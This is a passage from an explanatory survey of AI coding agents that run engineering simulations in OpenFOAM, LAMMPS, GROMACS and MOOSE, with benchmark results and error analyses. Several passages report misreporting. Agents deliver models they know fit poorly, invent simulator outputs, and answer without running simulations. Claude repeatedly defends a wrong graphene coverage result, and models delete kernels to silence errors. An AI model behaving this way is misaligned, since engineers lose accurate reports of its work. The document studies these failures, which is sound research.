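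Even here, physics-based solvers are still in use. A senior official at the center points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models produced the baseline on which the AI models were trained, and forecasters still blend both kinds. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) announced that it runs its AI system "side by side" with its physics-based one. AI models also have validity ranges that depend on the quantity predicted. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe AI weather models as very good at predicting storm paths but prone to underestimating storm strength.

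### Whether one-off designs could do the same

A one-off engineering design gets almost none of the feedback that lets weather forecasters correct their methods by the next season. For Columbia's foam strike and the Nicoll Highway excavation, there was no set of comparable past outcomes for a model to learn from, and the first decisive outcome was the accident. The designer of a retaining wall may get only one result, and it may take years to arrive.

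As with weather, some engineering could generate records of this kind, because companies build wind turbines, car engines and other machines in large numbers and monitor them in use. A fitted model might then beat a solver for the next unit of the same design, but the results with the changed devices suggest that relying on it for a new design would be much less safe.

DeepMind's success also gives little reason to trust a program that an agent improvises. A team trained DeepMind's model on decades of data, and independent forecasters scored it over a full season. An improvised program has had neither that training nor that testing. Some agents have also invented a simulator's outputs when experimenters took the simulator away. Once a learned model has a record like DeepMind's, it is an established tool, and an agent can call it through a wrapper like any other.

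The case for wrapping is therefore an argument for using whatever has been tested on similar problems, which is usually a solver. Access to PHREEQC roughly doubled the scores of the best models. When no suitable tool exists, an agent may have to build one, and the Modelica results support building it from tested components and checking it against a stated error limit, an energy balance and experiments the agent has not seen. Developers can also train an AI model to choose between these routes or decline the task. The choice is hard to leave to the agent's own judgment, because in 23 of the 40 poor Modelica fits, the agent noted a problem but delivered the model anyway.

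## OpenFOAM and molecular dynamics: what agents' success rates count

Researchers have tested agents on OpenFOAM, the open-source fluid-flow package, since 2024. Published success rates range from 0 to 100%, partly because the teams counted different things. Some counted runs that finished, some compared the input files with reference files, and some compared the computed flow with a reference calculation. Counting finished runs can overstate success. When GPT-5.4 used PHREEQC, about one question in six ended in an input file that ran but described the wrong problem, and a benchmark that counted finished runs would have recorded those as successes.

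### How an OpenFOAM agent works

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes Foam-Agent, a multi-agent system that automates the whole OpenFOAM workflow from one plain-language request. Separate components plan the case, build the mesh, write the input files, run the solver, review errors and plot the results.

Such systems rarely write a case from scratch. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 400 tutorial cases in OpenFOAM, each with a working set of input files. ChatCFD, a system from 2025, looks up the solver it needs and fetches file templates from matching tutorials.

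In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got similar behaviour from a general coding agent by changing only its instructions.

1. It searches the tutorial folders for the right solver, turbulence model or boundary condition, and copies the closest case.
2. It changes only the settings that the request requires.
3. It builds the mesh and runs the solver to the requested end time.
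4. If the run fails, it finds the first error in the log, corrects it and runs the case again.

In one run, the input file named a type of gas mixture, "perfectGas", that this version of OpenFOAM does not support. The log reported the error and listed "pureMixture" as the supported option. The agent swapped the two, which took no knowledge of physics, and the run got past the error.

As with the motorcycle tutorial, the agent copies the case's assumptions, so a bad match is risky. Fan and colleagues describe how a search based on similar wording can return a "cyclone" case for a request about homogeneous isotropic turbulence, which has the same statistics at every point and in every direction. A cyclone is a strongly swirling flow, so almost nothing in that case would carry over. Their system, PhyNiKCE, labels each tutorial by solver, turbulence model and compressibility, and uses fixed rules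 to prevent incompatible settings. On cases taken from research papers instead of tutorials, they report that accuracy rose from 26% with ChatCFD's method to 51% with PhyNiKCE. Checking consistency alone would not have caught the error in the instrument pod case at Mach 0.8, though, because its fixed-density settings were all compatible with each other.

### What FoamBench measures

Many of these agents have a score on FoamBench, the OpenFOAM part of the CFDLLMBench benchmark suite. FoamBench has 110 basic tasks from tutorials and 16 advanced tasks that experts wrote. A wrong simulation can score well on any of its four measures.

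| Measure | What it checks | A wrong case that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The case runs to the end | A flow around an obstacle that is missing from the mesh |
| Structure | The case has the same files and folders as the reference | The right files with the wrong contents |
| File similarity | The text resembles the reference files | Files that differ by one word, such as the name of the solver |
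| Field error | The computed velocities and pressures are close to the reference run | A case that shares a mistake with the reference |

Xiao and colleagues gave four obstacle-flow tasks to an agent that used the language model MiniMax-M2.1. In two of them, the mesh did not contain the obstacle, although a solver can still run on an empty channel. In a third, the agent reused a tutorial's mesh without moving the cylinder to the requested position. With GPT-5.2, the agent built usable meshes and completed all four tasks.

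Text similarity can score a simulation setup too low or too high. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives a missing file zero and scores every other file on its resemblance to the reference. Foam-Agent scored zero on 8 of the 30 tasks, in several cases because it had finished its work but left out a required file. Changing simpleFoam to rhoSimpleFoam would barely lower the score, since it adds only three letters to one line, but it changes the physics of the whole run.

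Field error is the strictest of the four, but how strict depends on the threshold. The usual normalised mean-squared error (NMSE) is the average squared difference from the reference, divided by the average square of the reference. An NMSE of 0.1 means a typical error of √0.1, or 32%, which is loose for most engineering decisions. As with PHREEQC's answer key, the reference is another simulation, not a measurement. If the reference had been run with simpleFoam at Mach 0.8, an agent that correctly chose rhoSimpleFoam would lose marks.

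### From specialised systems to general coding agents

MetaOpenFOAM, an early multi-agent system from 2024, had only eight test tasks, and its developers ran each one ten times. Later tests were larger. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 results for Foam-Agent and ChatCFD. In 2026, general agents caught up with these specialised systems. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) describes FlamePilot, a single agent that ran every advanced FoamBench case. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code with no simulation-specific parts added.

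| Agent | Test | Score | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent, 2025 | FoamBench, 110 basic tasks | 88.2% | The run finished, according to Qu and colleagues |
| Foam-Agent, 2025 | FoamBench, 16 advanced tasks | 62.5% | The run finished |
| ChatCFD, 2025 | 315 tutorial and altered cases | 82.1% | The run finished |
| ChatCFD, 2025 | The same 315 cases | 68.1% | Conditions, physical models and flow features were right |
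| FlamePilot, January 2026 | FoamBench, 16 advanced tasks | 100% | The case could run |
| OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.1, February 2026 | 9 of the advanced tasks, close to tutorials | 100% | The run finished |
| OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.1, February 2026 | The same 9 tasks | 78% | NMSE was below 0.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6, September 2026 | FoamBench, 110 basic tasks | 96.4% | Field error was below a threshold set for each case |

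ChatCFD and OpenCode each have scores on two criteria for the same cases. On the stricter criterion, ChatCFD scores 14 points lower and OpenCode passes two fewer of its nine tasks.

Shi and Zhang compare their single agent's success rate of 96.4% (106 of 110 tasks) with the 88.2% (97 tasks) reported in Foam-Agent's own paper. If Qu and colleagues are right that the 88.2% counts finished runs, the single agent's lead is larger than it looks, because it met a stricter test.

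Foam-Agent's score came from an earlier language model, so the comparison doesn't show that one agent is better than several. The project's own page, csml-rpi's *Foam-Agent*, now reports a 100% success rate on the same 110 tasks with Opus 4.6. The language model also made a difference in *SwarmFoam* (2026), which presents another multi-agent system. Replacing DeepSeek-Chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised that system's pass rate by 30%. Specialised structure probably helps weak models more than strong ones.

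Shi and Zhang also varied the help that their agent received. With no tutorials it solved 89 of the 110 tasks, with a list of tutorials that it could open it solved 102, and when they required it to read the relevant one it solved 106. An instruction to reflect on its files before running them made no difference. Repair mattered a great deal. With at most two OpenFOAM commands per task, usually one to build the mesh and one to run the solver, the agent solved 79 tasks; with ten it solved all 106. (Some of that gain isn't repair, since certain cases need extra commands even when nothing goes wrong.)

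The tutorial result is a reason for caution about the 96.4% score. FoamBench's basic tasks come from the tutorials, so an agent that must read the relevant tutorial starts very close to the answer. Its score shows that it can adapt a sound case. Repair is also safer on these tasks, because the physical assumptions were right before the agent changed anything.

### Harder tasks and stricter checks

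*EasyFoam* (2026) tests three earlier systems (MetaOpenFOAM 2.0, Foam-Agent and ChatCFD) on ExtFoamBench, a set of 100 new tasks. A result is accepted only if it meets numerical tolerances and gives the requested quantities accurately. All three systems scored zero, even when the researchers doubled the tolerances. On the original FoamBench, Foam-Agent finished more runs than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD had more results accepted, so their ranking depended on the criterion. EasyFoam's developers were comparing these systems with their own and gave all of them the same fairly small language model, so the zero scores are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

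Qu and colleagues built their test around city wind studies, in which planners compare several designs or wind directions. They gave up to 60 points for structure, meaning the required files, a record of the runs and the raw data. To award the remaining points, for numerical results, a separate program recalculated the reported quantities from the raw output and compared them with references. On 30 OpenFOAM tasks, an ordinary agent scored at least 60 points on 28 but earned numerical points on only 6.

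Not all of the other 24 had wrong wind speeds. A missing time label or a file left over from an earlier run can also stop the program from recalculating a result. This is still a serious failure for a planning decision, because nobody can trace the number back to a simulation. When the researchers added fixed checks during the run, the same language model earned numerical credit on 17 tasks and full marks on three. Another team has taken this approach further with GEOS.

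Engineers who use these agents in practice can review the cases themselves. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a study of injector designs with help from GPT-5.5 while engineers reviewed the work. The team then kept the settings, scripts and review records together for routine reuse, which limits later agents to a case that people have examined.

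### A mechanics benchmark that separates crashes from wrong answers

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often simulations run but are wrong. In its benchmark, MecEng, a language model writes a simulation of a machine from a text description. The simulation is written for Exudyn, a program that computes the motion of connected bodies. The rigid-body part has 50 types of task, from a mass on a spring to a simple car, each with 20 random sets of dimensions and weights.

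A program then compares the result with an expert's model. It checks whether the simulation runs and whether the parts' connections, movement, and properties such as mass and stiffness match the expert's. Overall success requires passing every check.

For the eight best open-weight models (those anyone can download), an average of 9.9% of tasks did not run, and 17.1% ran but failed another check.

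| Model | Did not run | Ran but failed a check | Share of failures that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of eight open-weight models | 9.9% | 17.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 97% |

Stronger models produce fewer crashes and fewer silent errors, but crashes decline much faster. Almost all of Opus 4.8's remaining errors are silent. An engineer who sees a model's simulations crash less often might reasonably start to trust them just when crashes have stopped being a useful warning.

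The 17.1% includes simulations that produced the correct motion but failed another check. The figure for the open-weight models is 12.6% if we count only simulations that ran but gave the wrong motion. The models connected the parts correctly in 88.6% of tasks, and most of these mistakes were instead a wrong mass, joint axis or starting speed.

In a harder task with flexible parts, the models had to stand a table on the ground. The table's origin was at the center of the tabletop, so the origin's height should be the leg length plus half the tabletop's thickness. Many models used only the leg length, which puts the feet slightly below the floor.

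The models in this test wrote each simulation without seeing error messages. An agent with a repair loop would probably fix many of the 9.9%, but it would get no error messages to work from on the 17.1%. While checking failures, Gerstmayr and colleagues found that the best model's answers had exposed about as many human mistakes in the tasks and the experts' reference solutions as the model itself made on the rigid-body tasks.

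### Convergence as a stopping rule

An agent without a reference answer needs another sign that it has finished, and convergence is the easiest to find. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models, mostly from 2025, chose numerical settings such as mesh size for eleven simulators. A choice counted as a success if the simulator's output was close enough to a reference that the researchers had found by systematic search. The models succeeded 45 to 62% of the time with one guess, and 66 to 81% with up to ten tries.

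Experts who read the logs found that models sometimes treated convergence as the only criterion and ignored other signs of trouble. In one example, a solver computes the steady temperatures in a plate by sweeping repeatedly over a grid until an error measure falls below a threshold, which the model set at 0.1. The tool checked this choice by rerunning the case with a threshold ten times tighter. Both runs stopped after a single sweep, so their results were identical. The tool reported a difference of zero and marked the run as converged, and the model accepted it.

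Two clues suggested that the calculation had not converged. The results from two independent settings matched exactly, which almost never happens, and the reported operation count was 10,201, which is one pass over a grid of 101 by 101 points. But much of the fault lay in the tool, which returned "converged" for a calculation that had barely started. A wrapper could have caught this by requiring more than one sweep. Cao and colleagues do not say how often this happened, so the example shows only that it can happen. An agent working with MOOSE, a simulation framework used for reactors, later made a more serious version of the mistake when its run converged but solved the wrong equations.

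### Why force fields and time steps have validity ranges

Molecular dynamics programs compute how atoms move by repeatedly calculating the force on every atom and using Newton's laws to find where the atoms will be a very short time later. The force field and the time step, both chosen in the input file, have validity ranges that the program mostly does not enforce.

A force field is a set of formulas and fitted constants that stands in for the quantum mechanics of the atoms. Many force fields treat a chemical bond as a spring, whose pull grows in proportion to the stretch x. The Morse curve is more realistic. It gives the energy as D(1 − e^(−ax))², where D is the energy needed to break the bond and a sets its stiffness. The two agree well for small stretches. At ax = 0.05, about 0.025 ångströms for a typical bond, the spring pulls 8% harder than the Morse bond. At ax = 0.69, where the Morse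 bond's pull is strongest, the spring pulls 2.8 times as hard, and its pull keeps growing with further stretch. Because the spring never breaks, a simulation of a material hot enough to decompose could finish normally with every molecule intact.

In molecular dynamics, the time step has to be short compared with the fastest vibration in the system. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice of time step to explain three classes of error. Suppose a user asks for a step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent uses 1 femtosecond, the error is benign, because the run takes longer but the physics is still correct. If it uses 10, the error is loud, because the simulation crashes. If it uses 3, the error is silent, because the run finishes but its thermodynamics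 are wrong.

A short calculation shows why these values behave so differently. A bond between hydrogen and a heavier atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds. In velocity Verlet, a standard method of moving the atoms forward, a vibration with true frequency ω comes out with a different frequency ω′, where

sin(ω′Δt/2) = ωΔt/2

and Δt is the time step. The right-hand side must stay below 1, because no sine can exceed it. For this bond the limit is 10/π, or about 3.2 femtoseconds.

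| Time step | Frequency of the hydrogen bond | Class of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | 1.7% too high | Benign |
| 2 femtoseconds | 8% too high | None, as requested |
| 3 femtoseconds | 31% too high | Silent |
| 10 femtoseconds | No stable vibration; the motion grows about 37-fold per step | Loud |

At 3 femtoseconds the calculation is just inside the limit, so it remains stable while getting the vibration badly wrong.

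The safe time step also depends on other lines of the input file. In one stage of their workflow, Park and colleagues give hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, which is three times heavier, so that the liquid settles with less computing. A carbon-tritium bond vibrates about 1.6 times more slowly, so a step of 3 femtoseconds gives an error of about 7% instead of 31%. A wrapper with a single maximum time step would be either too strict for the heavy atoms or too lax for the light ones.

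### MDGYM: from starting a simulation to a correct quantity

*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 tasks with LAMMPS and GROMACS, two widely used molecular dynamics programs. Easy tasks require quantities that the program reports almost directly, such as pressure. Medium tasks require more analysis of the output, and hard tasks require special procedures, such as stretching a material to find its stiffness. An agent solved a task only if every requested quantity was within 5% of its value in the experts' reference simulation.

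| Stage reached | Claude Code, easy | Codex, easy | Claude Code, hard | Codex, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started a simulation | 84% | 98% | 68% | 60% |
| Gave an answer | 33% | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Every quantity correct | 21% | 21% | 4% | 4% |

On medium tasks, Claude Code solved 7% and Codex 4%. The first stage in the table is less strict than FoamBench's execution measure because it counts simulations that started and then failed. On most of the easy tasks, the agents started a simulation but did not give an answer. On the hard tasks, about five out of six answers were wrong.

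The low scores are partly due to the time limit. Each agent had five minutes plus three times the running time of the reference simulation, so if the reference took ten minutes, the agent had 35 minutes to plan, write, run, repair and analyse its own. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may penalise agents that think for longer before they act. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Five human experts got 87 of 95 individual quantities within the 5% tolerance, but this isn't directly comparable with the agents' scores, which count whole tasks.

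Kumar and colleagues' error counts only partly support their conclusion that agents lack physical understanding more than coding skill. Syntax errors, which are easy to notice, were the largest class for both commercial agents, at 37% of Claude Code's errors and 50% of Codex's. Other errors did involve physics. In LAMMPS, 17.6% of errors were wrongly specified forces between atoms, and 13.6% were "lost atoms", which fly out of the simulated region, often because the starting arrangement was unstable. In GROMACS, the most common problem was a mismatch between the atoms' coordinates and the description of their bonds.

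A correct simulation can still lead to a wrong answer if the analysis is poor. For example, to find the temperature at which a polymer turns glassy, researchers fit one straight line to its density at low temperatures and another at high temperatures, then take the temperature where the lines cross. Choosing different temperature ranges for the fits moves the crossing point.

Qwen3-Coder, one of the open-weight models, answered 58% of the easy tasks but started simulations in only 23%, so it answered at least 35% of them without starting one. It solved only about 2% of the easy tasks.

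### Paimon: counting silent errors

Park and colleagues built Paimon, a multi-agent system for molecular dynamics, and counted its errors by class. They first had one of its agents repeatedly write a LAMMPS input script for the same task. A language model marked each script against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and human experts who checked 50 of them agreed with it every time. No script contained a syntax error, because the agent used LAMMPS's own checker before submitting.

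On the simplest of three tasks, measuring how far lithium ions move through a battery liquid, only 1% of the basic agent's scripts were correct. The user had asked it to remove any drift of the whole liquid, but the agent chose an option that sounds right and subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions instead. LAMMPS accepts this option, and the result looks like an ordinary measurement. When the researchers added a second model to mark the relevant passages of the manual, 66% of the scripts passed.

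The most complex task, depositing copper on a surface, produced less dangerous errors than the simple task, which gave wrong numbers that looked plausible. Even with stronger models, only 64% of the copper scripts passed, but the two serious errors in the five scripts that experts examined were both failures that an agent could notice.

A separate group of reviewing models, which Park and colleagues call the critic, also raised the pass rate on a heat-conduction task from 72% to 95%, mainly by spotting that the agent had left out an option the manual requires. Shi and Zhang found that reflection adds nothing, but their agent was a strong model reviewing its own work, and it had little room to improve on tasks close to the tutorials. Paimon's critic was a stronger model than the one that wrote the script.

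The researchers then ran the whole lithium workflow 30 times with Paimon and 30 times with a single agent that had the same tools and instructions.

| Outcome | Paimon | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| No error, or a benign one | 26 | 17 |
| Silent error | 4 | 12 |
| Loud error | 0 | 1 |

Counting finished runs would hide nearly all of this difference. Park and colleagues warn that they did not try to build the best single agent, so the table is weak evidence that several agents work better than one. It is better evidence that silent errors are common even when an agent has expert instructions, since they occurred in 13% of one system's runs and 40% of the other's.

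Whether experts classed some of Paimon's errors as silent depended on what the agent told the user. The agent's instructions were to extend a simulation if the ions' motion did not fit a straight line well enough. In four runs the fit fell slightly short and the agent reported the result anyway. In three of them it told the user that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run, so the experts classed the error as benign. In the fourth it gave the result without a warning, and the experts classed the error as silent.

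## A reactor model in MOOSE: converged results from the wrong equations

An agent that copies an OpenFOAM tutorial starts from equations that someone else has assembled correctly. MOOSE, an open-source framework for problems that combine heat, flow, mechanics and chemistry, leaves more of that job to the user. The input file lists each term of the equations as a separate object, called a kernel, and MOOSE solves the equations those kernels form. Omitting a kernel, or replacing it with a similar one, changes the physics and often produces no error message.

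*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher built such a model with AI assistants. It simulated a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil. The researcher had studied electrical engineering and could program a little, but had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE. GPT-5.4 (later 5.5) in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code wrote the input files, and the researcher ran them and checked the results.

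### Six stages, each with its own test

The furnace tube is 60 centimetres long and 2.54 centimetres wide. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane enter at 300 K and about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and the furnace heats the middle of the tube to 1273 K. Methane reacts on the hot copper and leaves its carbon behind.

The researcher tried requesting the complete model in a single prompt, building it in six stages, and building it in the same six stages with four instructions taken from published research. Each stage had a test that was set before work on that stage began.

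| Stage | What it adds | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No loss of methane without a reaction |
| 3 | Flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heating of the flow | The gas speeds up as its density falls |
| 5 | Transport in gas of varying density | Mass balances within 1%; no loss of methane without a reaction |
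| 6 | Reaction on the copper | Coverage stays between 0 and 1; methane balances within 0.3%; switching off the reaction restores the Stage 5 result |

Neither convergence alone nor an assistant's explanation counted as a pass. The single prompt never produced a simulation that converged, so its failure was obvious, whereas the staged models converged even when they were wrong, as some of them were.

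### Methane that disappeared without a reaction

The flow carries methane through each unit of area at a rate ρuY, where ρ is the density of the gas, u is its velocity and Y is the fraction of its mass that is methane. The transport term in the equation should therefore be ∇·(ρuY), where ∇· measures how much more leaves a small region than enters it. Without the literature instructions, both assistants chose a kernel that computes ∇·(uY) instead. The two terms are equivalent only if the density is constant.

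In steady flow the gas as a whole is conserved, so ∇·(ρu) = 0, and the two terms expand to

∇·(ρuY) = ρu·∇Y

∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u.

If methane is evenly mixed, Y is the same everywhere and the first expression is zero, as it should be. The second still contains Y∇·u, which is zero only if the gas does not expand. In the heated zone, ∇·u was about 100 per second, so in the calculation the extra term removed methane much as a chemical reaction would.

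Heating the gas from 300 to 1273 K at nearly constant pressure divides its density by 4.24 and multiplies its speed by the same factor. In the simplified case where the flow alone carries the methane, the wrong equation would keep u times Y constant along the tube, so Y would fall to 24% of its inlet value even with no reaction.

The real runs also included diffusion. With the wrong kernel, methane dipped by only 0.7%, but the dip was centred on the copper, where a reaction would use methane up. An attempt to suppress the dip by removing most of the transport by flow made the false loss worse, and methane fell to 27% of its inlet value in the heated zone. Chiang and He call this a "false summit", a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics.

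Checking only the flow speed would not have caught the error. The gas entered at 3.45 metres a second and peaked at about 27, which is roughly Mach 0.04 in this hot mixture. The one-line check for the instrument pod stops a run only above Mach 0.3, so it would have allowed a constant-density kernel. Speed changes the density by less than 0.1% at Mach 0.04. The 76% drop in density came from heating, so a wrapper would also need to compare the highest and lowest temperatures.

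The best test was to switch off the reaction and see whether methane still disappeared. Stage 2 included this test, but the model had no flow until Stage 3, so the wrong kernel could not yet affect the result. The test also has to cover the whole tube, because the gas cools back to 300 K before the outlet. In the simplified case, the methane therefore returns to its inlet value there, and comparing only the two ends would miss the error.

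The researcher could not fix the error just by adding a density, because the chosen kernel does not accept one. One workaround left a mass imbalance of 4.4%. The researcher eventually built a correct model using a different family of kernels, written for variable-density gas, and the false loss fell below 0.01%.

### A surface that filled in half a second

The second failure came at Stage 6, with Claude, and the literature instructions were in force. The model had to compute θ, the fraction of the copper that graphene covers:

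dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch)/Γ.

J_dep is the rate at which carbon settles, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a full layer. J_dep must include a factor of (1 − θ) raised to some power, because carbon settles more slowly as bare copper runs out.

Claude's first version left out both this factor and the etching. The second had a reaction boundary with no effect, a fixed methane concentration where it needed the local one, and inconsistent units. The third inverted a density formula, and graphene covered 98.5% of the copper after half a second. Chiang and He estimate that this should take on the order of 100 seconds, so the run was about 200 times too fast. The error is probably larger, because the rates they list for GPT's finished models give Γ/J_dep = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 7.13 × 10⁻⁸, or about 880 seconds.

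The third version converged, θ stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced to nearly machine precision, but none of the Stage 6 tests involved time.

When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it by citing the reactor's low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast gas brings in fresh material. Challenged a second time, Claude gave the same argument in more detail, and the third time it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. Claude had already defended the two earlier versions in this way.

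The argument rests on real physics, which made it hard for a newcomer to reject. If methane arrives much faster than the copper uses it, the gas stays evenly mixed, so a low Damköhler number explains why the methane barely changed, but not why the copper filled so quickly. GPT also used the argument, for runs in which errors in the density formula had almost stopped the reaction. An explanation that fits both a reaction that has almost stopped and one that runs far too fast is not evidence that either result is correct. The researcher found the faults only by checking the equations and the code by hand.

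### The wrong inlet speed

GPT also set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 metres a second, but the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width give 3.45. The two values differ by a factor of 4.23, almost exactly the ratio of 1273 K to 300 K, so GPT probably calculated the speed at furnace temperature and used it at the cold inlet. The error remained through thirteen further prompts. Chiang and He call this "silent drift", meaning that an unchecked number or assumption passes from stage to stage.

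Stage 3 tested the flow by comparing the speed at the centre with the speed at the inlet, but that ratio is the same for any inlet speed, so the test could not detect a wrong one. The expected factor of 2, fixed in advance, was also doubtful. It is right for a round tube, but the models were flat two-dimensional slices, which behave like a channel between two plates and give a factor of 1.5.

### What the literature instructions changed

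The four instructions were that hydrogen both activates the reaction and etches the graphene, that transport must use ∇·(ρuY), that coverage must follow an equation with limits, and that partial pressure governs how densely graphene starts to form. The researcher wrote them as commands because the assistants followed commands better than background information.

| | GPT, without | GPT, with | Claude, without | Claude, with |
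|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, all stages | 36 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| Prompts, Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |
| Input files that converged on the first run | about 52% | 100% | about 85% | 100% |

Nearly all the savings came at Stage 6. Better instructions removed the crashes but left some of the silent errors. Claude still omitted the density from the diffusion term at Stage 5 and still got units wrong. The surface that filled in half a second came from a condition in which every input file converged on its first run.

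The study covers one furnace, one researcher and one attempt at each of the four staged combinations, 71 prompts in all, so the size of the savings is uncertain. The same person worked under both staged conditions, and the second benefited from what they had learned in the first. One instruction states the correct transport term, so fewer errors in that term were to be expected. The GPT version changed partway through, and the researcher classified the failures alone. Even the corrected models are not validated, because nobody calibrated their reaction rates against graphene grown in this furnace.

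### How often MOOSE runs solve the wrong equations

A larger test shows that the wrong kernel was not an isolated error. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 MOOSE problems. Each kernel represents a known term, so a program can identify the equations in an input file and compare them with an expert's.

The models first repaired their files using only the messages from failed runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 83% of the files then ran, but 40% of all files ran with the wrong physics. The shares for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were 40% and 39%. About half of the files that ran were therefore wrong. Both counts depend on lenient or arbitrary criteria. A file counted as running if the solver started before the first error, and as wrong if it scored below 0.85 on a weighted list of terms, boundary conditions and other settings.

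The models introduced some of the wrong physics while trying to fix errors. After an error about an undefined material property, a model would often delete the kernel that mentioned it. In one example, the deleted kernel described change over time, so the error went away but the file now described a steady state. Official documentation hardly helped, and 38% of DeepSeek's files still ran with the wrong physics when it had the documentation.

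The share fell to between 28 and 31% when the models listed the intended equations from the request and a program flagged where the file differed from that list. This catches a missing kernel, but it would not catch a mistake in the list itself. For example, if GPT had put 14.6 metres a second in the list, the file would have matched it.

### Judging a simulation before and after running it

Claude's defence of its coverage result is only one case. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether models can tell valid physics from invalid. They collected 32 short programs that solve standard equations for heat, waves and fluid flow, and made a copy of each that still ran but had a small defect, such as a flipped sign or an extra term.

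In the first test, eight open-weight models were given the code, the equation, a description in words and the numerical output for one system, and had to say whether all four agreed. The models reported a disagreement in 63% of the cases with broken code, but also in 47% of the cases with no fault, so a warning from such a model is weak evidence of a fault. When the code was at fault, the models blamed the numerical output in 21% of cases.

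The second test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model read a program and judged whether its physics was valid, then had up to six chances to run or analyse it before giving a final answer. On its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running or analysing the code added only 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 with reasoning switched off gained 9.3 points.

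Running the code did not always help Gemini 2.5, the weaker model. Each valid program was paired with a broken version. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 rated the broken version higher in 12% of pairs before running the programs and 13% after. With reasoning, that share fell from 15% to 6%. Even after running the code, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning accepted only 25% of the valid programs that contained misleading comments. Gemini 3.7 was much harder to mislead.

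Berman and colleagues also checked the reasons behind correct verdicts on broken code, using another model to compare each explanation with the real defect. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 made a false claim about the code in 21% of its explanations and missed every defect in 31%. In one case with reasoning off, it saw the solution blow up and blamed a correct formula for the speed of a shock wave, when the real defect was a flipped sign elsewhere. Gemini 3.7 named at least one real defect every time and made false claims in 3 to 5% of cases. A human expert who reviewed 20 explanations mostly agreed with the judging model but found slightly fewer false claims by Gemini 2.5.

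An agent that correctly judges a run to be wrong but misidentifies the cause knows enough to reject the run but not to fix it. If it blames the shock formula, it will edit a correct line and leave the sign error in place.

These results probably overstate how well the models would judge a full engineering simulation. The programs averaged 58 lines, and many defects made the numbers grow without limit, which is obvious when the program runs. The graphene model had no such sign. Even in these tests, Gemini 3.7 on its high setting once approved a wave program with a spurious force in it. It ran a numerical check that gave the values it expected but did not test for the extra force.

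### Agents that test their own work

That mistake is common among agents that write finite-element programs and test them before submitting. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied 249 runs in which an agent submitted a wrong program. In 73% of them the agent's tests did not cover the conditions that mattered, in 70% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the program. A run could have several of these faults. The mass balance in the graphene model was also a generic consistency check. It was nearly perfect, but it did not test whether the copper filled at the right rate.

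These figures describe only failures, so they do not show how often self-testing works. Language models also sorted the runs, and the first three agreed completely on only 104 of the 249. Still, the shared errors are a reason to give the testing to a second agent. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The tester could run the program but not read its source, and it had to approve everything that went in. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed reached 88.8%, against at most 78.8% for any model working alone. Part of the gain may come from the models themselves, because the researchers did not run these two as single agents with the same tools.

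Writing programs and testing them also seem to be different skills. When the models worked without running any code, Fable had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's.

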